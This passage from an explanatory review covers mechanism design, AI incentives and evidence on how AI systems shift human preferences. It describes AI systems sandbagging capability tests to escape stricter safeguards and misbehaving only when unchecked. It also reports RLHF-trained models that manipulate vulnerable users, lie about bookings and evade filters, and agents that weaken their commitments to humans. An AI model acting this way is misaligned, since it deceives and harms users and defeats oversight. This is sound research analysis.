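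In the second case, she would like to restrict the strong system more, so it would deliberately fail the test to get the weak system's looser cap. Her best option is to give both the same cap, which makes the test useless. Bergemann and colleagues proved both results for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias first rises with capability and then falls, the best policy gives a range of intermediate systems the same cap and relaxes it for the most capable ones.

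AI companies' safety policies generally require stricter safeguards for systems with more dangerous capabilities. In this model, that gives a system that dislikes restrictions a reason to sandbag, and the system doesn't need to understand the policy to do so. If developers retrain every system they catch misbehaving, the systems they don't retrain may include some that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

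The policies may still be sound, because the model assumes that the test score is a developer's only evidence and that the system controls it completely. Researchers have tried to uncover hidden abilities by adding small amounts of noise to an AI model, and any method that worked would restore some value to testing. The model also requires the designer to know how bias varies with capability, which is one of the things people disagree about most.

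The designer must also keep her promises. Suppose a company promises that a high score will never reduce a system's access, then learns from the score that the system is strong and tightens the cap anyway. A system that expects this will underperform despite the promise. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is static, and that designers who revise the rules after seeing how agents behave need a dynamic theory. They also use other examples with similarly simple payoffs to explore how agents can discipline one another and how a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one.

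Using these rewards in training creates a further difficulty. In the model, a system's preferences are fixed and a reward only gives it a reason to behave differently, but in reinforcement learning rewards also change the system itself. Bergemann and colleagues discuss one reading on which a system's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. A designer who calculates rewards for one type of system may therefore turn it into another type by applying them.

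### When today's decision changes tomorrow's preferences

The same difficulty arises with people. Suppose the company chooses between X and Y again after a year, and the winner again pays what the loser reported. As long as A still values X at 3 and B still values Y at 4, honesty gives A nothing in either round, and A can't do better by lying. But suppose living with X for a year would lower B's value for Y from 4 to 1.

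| | Round 1 | Round 2 | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both groups are honest** | B wins and pays 3 | B wins and pays 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **A claims 5 in round 1 only** | A wins and pays 4 | A wins and pays 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 |

Group A now gains by exaggerating in the first round. It overpays there to weaken its rival in the second round, which A can then win honestly. Honesty is still a group's best choice in each round taken alone, but not over the two rounds together.

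If B expects this, it will exaggerate too. Winning the first round is worth 5 to A, which gets 3 from the setting and 2 from winning cheaply later. It is also worth 5 to B, which gets 4 now and keeps a gain of 1 in the next round. Both groups therefore report 5, and the company can no longer tell that B values its setting more.

Dynamic mechanism design can solve this if the company knows how preferences will change. The company would ask both groups for their values at the start and compare two-year plans. Choosing Y twice is worth 4 + 4 = 8, X twice is worth 3 + 3 = 6, Y then X is worth 7, and X then Y is worth 4. The company would pick Y twice and charge B 6, the most A could have had without B. To get X in both years, A would have to pay 8 for something worth 6, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

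Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki extended this idea in 2010 to people whose values keep changing and who report them each period. Their dynamic pivot mechanism charges each person for the effect of her report on everyone else, now and in the future. It can handle changes that its own decisions cause, as in this example, but only if the designer knows the probability of each change.

Nobody knows these probabilities for AI systems. A developer can't say how using one version of a model for a year will change what a group wants from the next version. It can't rely on the groups to tell it either, because group A would gain by claiming that group B will soon lose interest in Y.

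Participants may also change one another's preferences outside the mechanism. Suppose A can spend 1 on a campaign that lowers B's value for Y to 1 before the first round. A then wins both rounds and pays 1 each time, for a total gain of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 after the cost of the campaign. Every report is honest, but the company can't charge A for the harm to B because it sees only B's new, lower value. In Hao and Duan's setting, a labeler could do something similar if the model she helps to train changes customers' tastes, because she would get extra weight for predicting a change that she helped to cause.

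Knowing how preferences change does not settle whose evaluation should count. If living with X for a year would make B value it at 6, a company that maximizes total value will impose X on B to change B's preferences, just as an AI that maximizes real-time reward changes Bob's.

Rules can also affect how well people know what they want. In most research on mechanisms for people who make mistakes, the mistakes are fixed in advance. *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Perception* (2024) instead lets the rules influence how likely people are to misperceive their own preferences. For example, a binding yearly vote may make employees think harder than a weekly survey does. If the company switched from the survey to the vote and the reports changed, the employees might have paid more attention rather than changed their preferences.

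### When incentives weaken goodwill

Designers usually assume that a new incentive adds to the reasons people already have. Suppose a parent would gain 11 by collecting her child late from day care but lose 15 to guilt, so she arrives on time. A fine of 10 should give her even more reason to be punctual, since she would now lose 25 by being late. But if she sees the fine as the price of arriving late and stops feeling guilty, she arrives late, because she gains 11 and loses only 10.

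In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a field experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers began to fine parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centers roughly doubled. When the centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness remained high.

Returning to the old rule therefore did not bring back the old behavior. Parents may have come to see late collection as a service they could buy, which would be a change in their preferences or in the norm they followed. They may instead have learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late, which would be a change in their beliefs. Gneezy and Rustichini discuss both explanations, but attendance records alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

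Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012). They found that incentives often weaken people's ethical or generous motives, an effect known as crowding out. Incentives sometimes strengthen those motives instead, though this seems less common. So a designer can't assume that the effects of payments and goodwill simply add up, or that every payment does harm.

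This matters for the RLHF Game because its payments are designed for groups that care only about their own reward. A hospital that would have reported honestly out of professional duty may start to see exaggeration as influence it can buy. It would still lose by exaggerating under a correct VCG payment, but it might not under the approximations that take less computation, and the provider would have weakened the sense of duty that had kept the reports honest. No experiment has tested whether this happens when people give feedback to language models.

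### Preferences without reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism, that mechanism design uses the wrong information. It argues that a ranking of options mixes people's values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. If someone ranks her career above her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Institutions then lose more information as they pass it along. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement statistic for a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for its investors.

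Because a ranking of preferences doesn't include reasons, it also can't show whether a change is moral progress or drift. Edelman and colleagues point out that when a society comes to reject slavery, a model of preferences records only that people's rankings changed. A working draft by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force, which includes some of the same researchers, lists mechanism design among the inadequate tools and argues that utility theory was not made for people who discover and reshape their preferences over time.

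Economists have tried to repair preference models by ignoring choices people make while addicted, or by correcting preferences for bias and missing information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and can't do so from the preferences alone.

One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which impose a structure on what can count as a value without specifying which values are right. For example, something might count as a value only if people care about it for its own sake, or a change might count as an improvement only if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. In one existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice. In one case, the question is how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.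 People who would give opposing slogans about abortion may still agree that the answer should be kind and supportive.

A thick model would include the reason group B's value for Y fell from 4 to 1. The company should accept the new value if B found that X did the job better, but perhaps not if B merely lost the habit of using Y. But asking groups for their reasons creates a new incentive to lie. If considered values count for more than habits, A will learn to describe its liking for X as a considered value. A thick model therefore needs incentive compatibility too. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

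Bergemann and colleagues don't discuss this criticism, but their defense of their method suggests how an economist might answer it. An auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how bidders' brains work. Similarly, a designer can treat an AI's preferences as a summary of its stable choices and still predict how it will respond to incentives. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this view for economics as a whole in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). An economist could add that theories of changing preferences already exist. Edelman and colleagues mention several, though they say the ones that go furthest also borrow from thick models.

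The economists' answer is strongest when the designer's goal doesn't depend on the participants' preferences. An auctioneer, for example, wants revenue regardless of why the bidders bid. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the human's payoff is fixed in advance, and the AI's preferences matter only because they affect what it does. The RLHF Game differs because the provider's goal is to satisfy the preferences that the groups report. If one group has manipulated another into wanting less, the provider will train the model to satisfy the manipulated preferences, even if every group reports honestly.

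## Simulations and experiments with AI agents

A mechanism needs someone to enforce it. In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang supposes that people write AI agents' initial instructions but have no power over the agents afterwards. He asks whether the agents could hold one another to a norm of serving people. He proves four results about a simple model, then runs a similar economy in which a language model makes the decisions.

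### The farming game

Each barley farmer meets a random hops farmer. If both agree to trade, both get beer, which they can send to humans or invest in expansion. Some farms close every round, and their replacements go to existing farmers in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits its owner's constitution.

Suppose an altruist sends half its beer to humans and a selfish farmer sends none. If both trade equally often, the selfish farmer invests twice as much and gains new farms at twice the rate. A norm of sending beer to humans is harder to sustain than a norm of cooperation within a group, because cooperation can enrich the group enough to make up for what its members give up, while beer sent to humans doesn't benefit the agents who supply it.

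The agents' only weapon is refusing to trade, and Chassang assumes that they see each other's constitutions first. He represents a constitution as a list of yes-or-no rules:

- Share beer with humans.
- Refuse to trade with anyone who lacks the first rule.
- Refuse to trade with anyone who lacks the second rule, and so on for any finite number of steps.
- Refuse to trade with anyone whose constitution is weaker than one's own in any respect, including this rule.

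An altruist has only the first rule, an altruistic enforcer has the first two, and a norm enforcer has all of them. The constitutions spread according to the replicator equation, where the payoff is the beer invested in expansion.

### Norms that unravel and norms that hold

Chassang first uses deterministic evolutionary stability, which means that a population returns to its original state after a small group of any one new type appears once.

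His first proposition is that a population without the last, recursive rule can be stable only if it gives humans nothing. Nobody checks whether others follow the highest rule in use, so an agent that drops it loses no trading partners, and nothing drives such agents out. For example, suppose everyone shares half and refuses to trade with selfish agents. An agent that shares but trades with anybody does just as well, so such agents can accumulate by chance. Once they make up more than half the population, a selfish newcomer can trade with them, keep all its beer and outgrow everyone. An entirely selfish population, by contrast, is stable.

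The second proposition is that a population of norm enforcers is stable. They refuse to trade with anyone who has dropped any rule, so a few deviants can trade only with one another. If norm enforcers share half their beer, they recover from any group of invaders that makes up less than a third of the population.

But a single small invasion is a mild test. Stochastic evolutionary stability assumes a finite population in which mutations never stop, and asks where the population spends its time in the long run as mutations become rare. Chassang's third proposition is that norm enforcers fail this test against selfish agents. With N agents and a sharing rate of s, their long-run share of the population is

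(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

With 10 agents and a sharing rate of 0.5, this is 1/513, or about 0.2%. A single selfish mutant takes over a population of norm enforcers about 2.6% of the time, while a single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population about once in 20,000 attempts. A norm enforcer in the minority rarely spreads because it gives away half its beer and refuses most of its potential partners.

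This suggested a fix, the pragmatic norm enforcer, which trades with everyone and shares nothing while its type is in the minority. Above one threshold it trades only with its own type, and above a higher one it starts to share. The fourth proposition is that, if the thresholds are high enough, the population will consist entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time in the long run. In the example with 10 agents, if they start trading only with their own type at 50%, start sharing at 85% and share fully at 95%, the formulas put that proportion of time at about 99%.

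The norm is resilient because agents stop following it when it is burdensome. As a result, humans get nothing whenever fewer than 85% of the agents are pragmatic.

The third proposition also does not show how soon norm enforcers would fail. With 100 agents, the chance that one selfish mutant takes over is about four in a billion billion. If mutations were rare enough for the formula to apply, a norm that fails in the long run could still last longer than any real economy.

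### The same game played by language models

In the simulation, 100 farms play for 100 rounds, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes every decision. In each run, all the farms start with the same written constitution. The altruist constitution, for example, includes instructions to return at least 50% of the farm's beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. Each round, 40 farms change hands. Each farm also has a 25% chance of having the model rewrite one principle from scratch, using only the farm's latest results, and then the model revises the whole constitution. Chassang ran the simulation ten times with each starting constitution.

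| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| **Altruistic enforcer** | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| **Norm enforcer** | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| **Pragmatic norm enforcer** | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The pragmatic constitution did best, as the theory predicts. Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many productive trades. The share fell over time under all four constitutions. It averaged about 6% in the last 20 rounds under the first three, and was higher throughout under the pragmatic constitution. Few constitutions became purely selfish, but commitments to humans weakened, acquired conditions or were replaced by notes about growth and seeds.

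The reason the share fell is less clear. Chassang chose high rates of replacement and rewriting to make the simulation cheaper, so mutations are far more common than his third and fourth propositions assume. A constitution can hold ten principles. If each slot is equally likely to be rewritten, the sharing rule has a 2.5% chance of being replaced each round. At that rate, half of all lines of descent would lose the original rule within about 27 rounds, even if sharing put them at no disadvantage. A run that gave new farms to random owners would show how much of the decline comes from rewriting and how much from competition.

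The ranking of the constitutions may also be explained by how often each one mentions giving beer to humans. The altruist's constitution mentions it once, the two simpler enforcers' constitutions mention it twice, and the pragmatic one mentions it three times. A commitment that appears in several principles is more likely to survive when the model rewrites one of them, whether or not refusing to trade helps. Repeating the first rule in the altruist's constitution several times would test this.

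The ranking doesn't seem to be specific to one language model. In ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the shares were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%. The pragmatic constitution also came first in a test with gpt-5-mini, though norm enforcers did slightly worse than altruistic enforcers in one version. The gpt-5-mini test used only one run per constitution. Both models needed summaries of their partners' constitutions because they had trouble interpreting the originals.

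Enforcement depends on agents being able to see what governs their partners. If enforcers recognize a selfish partner only with probability q, a rare selfish mutant earns 1 − q, while an enforcer that shares half earns 0.5. Enforcement therefore works only if enforcers recognize the mutant more than half the time. A company can publish its model's constitution, as Anthropic does for Claude, but Chassang notes that it is harder to verify that the document guides every decision, and that a thorough check might expose trade secrets. He suggests that agents could judge one another by their conduct instead. He also acknowledges that agents can spread their aims without copying themselves, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when they passed ideas to one another through a message board.

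### Training on simulated users

In the farming game, humans only receive beer. In other simulations, language models play the people whose approval a developer uses for training. In the best-known example, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In each round, the model talked with these users, and an algorithm then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

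| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Therapy** | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| **Booking** | News that a booking had worked, when an error they couldn't see had stopped it | Claim success or put the user off the trip |
| **Advice** | A harmful choice, which they enjoyed at first | Leave out the risks |
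| **Politics** | Agreement with their opinions | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and sensible advice to everyone else. To see why so few are enough, suppose each user gives a reward of 1 for the kind of answer she likes and −1 for the other kind. Sensible advice for everyone then earns an average of 0.96, harmful encouragement for everyone earns −0.96, and giving each user what she rewards earns 1. Sensible advice for everyone would be the best policy if the model couldn't tell the users apart, but because it can, training rewards it for treating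 them differently.

This makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before, and their scores did not differ when 2% of users were exploitable. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of traveling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

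These results are only partly about influence incentives. A therapy conversation lasted for one reply, so the model could not change what a user wanted and then benefit from the change. It instead learned whose approval was easy to win. The advice setting is closer to Bob's case, because the user acts on the advice and then rates a later reply, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which should lead to more influence according to the theory of changing reward functions. Training became unstable, and the harm was not much greater than in conversations of one or two steps.

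It is unclear how well simulated users represent real people. The researchers argue that their result needs only a small minority of real users to reward bad behavior, and they give plausible reasons why some would. People like to hear that they are right, they rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and they often can't see what a chatbot has done. These reasons support the claim that such users exist, but they don't show how often those users would reveal that they are exploitable. Another language model wrote the simulated users' backgrounds, with instructions to make the exploitable ones seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot still targeted these users after the researchers removed the explicit label, but a real person in trouble may give fewer clues than a character written that way.

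In most settings, the user's ratings also came from the same version of Llama that was being trained, so the model may partly have learned Llama's quirks. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find and exploit a weakness in feedback, but only data from real users can show how common such weaknesses are. Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, citing the cost and the ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions.

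### Beliefs that come back as evidence

A model can also affect people without exploiting anyone, if it learns their opinions and repeats them back as though they were independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who consult one AI about an unknown quantity. Each round, every person takes a new, imperfect measurement and combines it with the AI's report. The AI bases its report on everyone's beliefs. Nobody corrects for the fact that the report already includes their own earlier views, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

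Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives each person's stated confidence, λ₂ how much weight each person gives the AI's, and N the number of people plus the AI. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group settles on a false value, with certainty, if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and reaches the truth otherwise. The left-hand side is the factor by which old confidence grows each time it travels from the people to the AI and back. At 1.1, an early opinion carries about 117 times its original weight after 50 trips, and new measurements can't compete with it. At 0.9, it keeps only half a percent of its weight. With 100 people, the group crosses the threshold if both λ₁ and λ₂ are just above 0.1.

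The theorem counts any value other than the exact truth as false, however small the error, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If the group locked in the average of its first 1,000 measurements, each typically off by 1, the result would typically be off by only about 0.03. The danger is greater when the early evidence is biased, or when the question is about values and more measurements wouldn't settle it. People in the model also never lower their trust in the AI, however badly its reports fit what they see.

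The simulation used opinions in place of numbers. A hundred GPT-4.1-Nano agents started with views on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarizing what they had all said. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. On Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire from the US Supreme Court, they began evenly balanced and finished at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

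Some convergence was almost certain, since the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The drift to the extremes is more interesting, because repeated averaging would have left a balanced group near the middle. But one language model played every agent and the authority, so its biases could have moved the group to one side. Replacing the authority with one that couldn't see the agents' views would help separate the effect of these biases from that of the feedback.

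Qiu and colleagues also searched about 840,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models for signs of lock-in. In conversations that touched on morality, politics or religion, the range of ideas in users' messages narrowed over time among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. The range tended to narrow faster after a new version of a model came out. The researchers treat this as early evidence, since other things may have changed at about the same time.

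### Measuring a language model's social preferences

In all these simulations, the modeler writes the agents' preferences into a constitution or a prompt. Economists have also tried to measure the preferences a language model already has by having it play the games they use with people. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, proposes this as a safety test that regulators could require before a company deploys an AI agent.

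They rely on an experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs, in 50 separate sessions. The researchers then looked for the parameters that best explained its choices, using a utility function whose main part is

own payoff − α × (how far the player is behind) − β × (how far the player is ahead)

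Economists call α envy and β guilt. A third parameter, the Kantian weight, measures how much a player cares about what would happen if the other player followed the same strategy. Chen and colleagues report a guilt parameter of 0.67 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.24 for people in an earlier study by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger. The envy parameter was 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for people.

A guilt parameter of 0.67 is large enough to make a player cooperate instead of defecting. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner has just cooperated can cooperate too, so that both get 45, or defect and get 90 while the partner gets 10. Ignoring the Kantian weight, defecting is worth 90 − 0.67 × 80 = 36.4 with GPT-4o's guilt parameter, where 80 is the gap between the two payoffs. That is less than the 45 from cooperating, so the player cooperates. With the human parameter, defecting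 is worth 70.8, so the player defects. In this situation, GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time and people cooperated 15% of the time.

GPT-4o's choices also barely responded to the payoffs. When the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 45 to 75, with smaller changes elsewhere, people's rate of cooperation in the same position rose from 15% to 40%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 90% to 100%. Its beliefs didn't match its behavior well. Across all versions, it cooperated 98% of the time after a partner had cooperated, but expected others to do so only 67% of the time.

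These two findings make the guilt parameter hard to interpret. In all six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, any guilt above about 0.56 makes it best to answer cooperation with cooperation, so a player with strong guilt would behave like a program that repays cooperation. Different payoffs could distinguish them. Suppose mutual cooperation paid 30 each, and defecting against a cooperator paid 100 and left the partner with 0. A player with a guilt parameter of 0.67 would defect, because 100 − 67 = 33, more than the 30 from cooperating. The program would still cooperate. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), who ran the experiment, treat the parameters in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* as a compact description of behavior and don't claim to have found the model's internal preferences.

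### How stable are the numbers?

The estimates differ even between two accounts of the same experiment. The February 2026 version of the study by Lu and colleagues gives GPT-4o a guilt parameter of 0.61, with a standard error of 0.014, and an envy parameter of 0.04. The other account's guilt estimate, 0.67, is more than four standard errors higher, and the envy estimates differ by far more. GPT-4o's guilt is still well above the human level in both accounts. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also found more guilt and less envy in language models than in people.

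Changing the model has a much larger effect. In the same games, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, though they did accept offers in the ultimatum game. Chen and colleagues write that other frontier models resemble GPT-4o, but that can't be true of these two. An estimate for one model is therefore a poor guide to the next, even from the same company, so a regulator would have to repeat the test with every release.

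Prompts had less effect in these games. Telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, or to reason like a Kantian, changed its average behavior somewhat but didn't make it respond to payoffs. Further training on 400 worked examples had a larger effect. Lu and colleagues trained one version to be selfish, using examples that implied zero for both the guilt parameter and the Kantian weight. Guilt fell from 0.61 to 0.22, but the Kantian weight rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Developers can evidently change these parameters but can't yet set them precisely.

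The best evidence on whether models' preferences are stable concerns risk rather than social preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, and they generally ranked the investments consistently. But the strength of their preferences was less stable, and could change when the researchers moved an option to a different place in the list or added a third option that was plainly worse. If social preferences behave the same way, the finding that GPT-4o is more averse than people to being ahead is more reliable than any particular estimate of its guilt.

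People's parameters also change with how the game is described. In *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), the human estimate for guilt was 0.19 when the instructions were neutral and 0.10 when they described the same choices as a market. A single human benchmark of 0.24 is therefore approximate too.

Even a stable parameter might not predict what a model does when its choices affect someone outside the game. Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents repeatedly set prices as competing sellers. When the prompt hinted that price cuts would hurt profits, GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, more than either retrained version. When the prompt stressed competition, it still charged slightly more than the competitive price. Going easy on the other player looks kind in a prisoner's dilemma, but when the players are sellers, it makes customers pay more.

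## Experiments with people and records of deployed systems

Only research on people can show whether the assumption of fixed preferences fails in practice, and by how much, because simulated users can't become lonely or attached to a chatbot. The best studies assign people at random to different AI systems, or to a period without AI, so that later differences between the groups are probably due to the AI. Most of these studies measure something easier to observe than preferences, such as opinions about a policy, judgments about a picture or feelings of loneliness.

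### Fourteen minutes of persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the policy by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The four experiments, the last of which was about donations, involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

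Compared with the control chat, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

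Most of the effect had faded 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the policies a second time. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

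These were probably changes in people's beliefs more than in their fundamental preferences. The AI mainly supplied factual claims, so someone who came to support a policy may have still wanted the same things but now expected the policy to achieve them. The changes could still be harmful, because inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

In the donation experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either. An AI rewarded for immediate donations would therefore gain much more from a single persuasive conversation than one rewarded only for donations made months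 later.

### Learning an AI's bias

People can also pick up a bias from an AI that isn't trying to persuade them. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was sadder or happier on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "sadder" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

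Another group then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before seeing the network's. They chose "sadder" 50% of the time before working with the network and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such drift.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias added, its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "sadder" every time, since nothing else helped it predict the answers. Similarly, a preference game without a KL penalty can turn a 51% majority for an answer into a policy of always giving that answer.

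However, this experiment measured judgments that could be right or wrong, not preferences, and it followed the loop only once, from people to the network and back to people. In another task, which involved moving dots, an accurate program made people more accurate. A biased program influenced people just as much as the accurate one, but they thought it had influenced them less. Users' own reports of whether an AI has changed their minds are therefore unreliable.

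### A month with a friendly chatbot

Preferences are more likely to change through repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, by adjusting its internal activations. The versions ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

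At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet after the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later. The relationship-seeking versions also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

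A developer who trains a model on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a friendly model after a month. The 6-point difference is harder to interpret because it is between friendly versions and deliberately cold ones, and the cold ones may have caused some of it by putting people off the idea of AI companionship.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a possible sign of dependence. That figure alone is not alarming, since about 68% of participants wanted the AI more over time and about 41% liked it less, and 28% would show both trends if the two were unrelated. The randomized comparison is more informative, and suggests that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a formal one.

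Some trials find no effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no detectable overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small one.

### Asking people whom they would choose

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, came closer to measuring a preference. In two experiments, 944 people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of the two for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked with a stranger.

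Shi and colleagues conclude that talking with an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But 68% of the people who talked with an AI had preferred one before the conversation, compared with 62% of those who talked with a stranger. Most of the gap between the groups afterward therefore came from people who became less keen on AI after talking with a stranger. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so it is hard to say how much talking with the AI changed anyone's preference.

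In their longer study, carried out with OpenAI, the researchers asked people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, and analyzed results from 981 people. The table shows how many said they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues.

| Assigned topic | At the start | After 28 days |
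|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| **Free choice** | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| **Impersonal** | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Across all three groups, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

This is the best evidence here that ordinary use can change a stated preference within a month, but the groups already differed at the start (31.6% versus 20.2%). If the groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and the gap may have arisen because different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, which helps but can't correct for every difference between those who stayed and those who left.

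A new belief may also explain the change. In the five-minute experiments, people who talked with an AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who has always wanted a sympathetic listener and learns that an AI can be one will choose differently without changing what she fundamentally wants.

### Going without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks.

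Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from an AI. Their desire for company may have stayed the same while their options for getting help changed.

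Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. But 76% of the two-week group answered this last survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so the two sets of respondents may no longer be comparable.

The follow-up also shows why researchers should measure stated preferences and behavior separately. People in the two-week group reported using AI much less than the others did. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, Zhao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The usage data are noisy and cover fewer people, so they don't prove the reports wrong. Still, they are a reason for caution about the results from Kirk and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues, which rely mostly on what people said they would do.

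### New options and new excuses

An AI can change how people behave without changing what they want. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machine agents to do tasks in which cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do.

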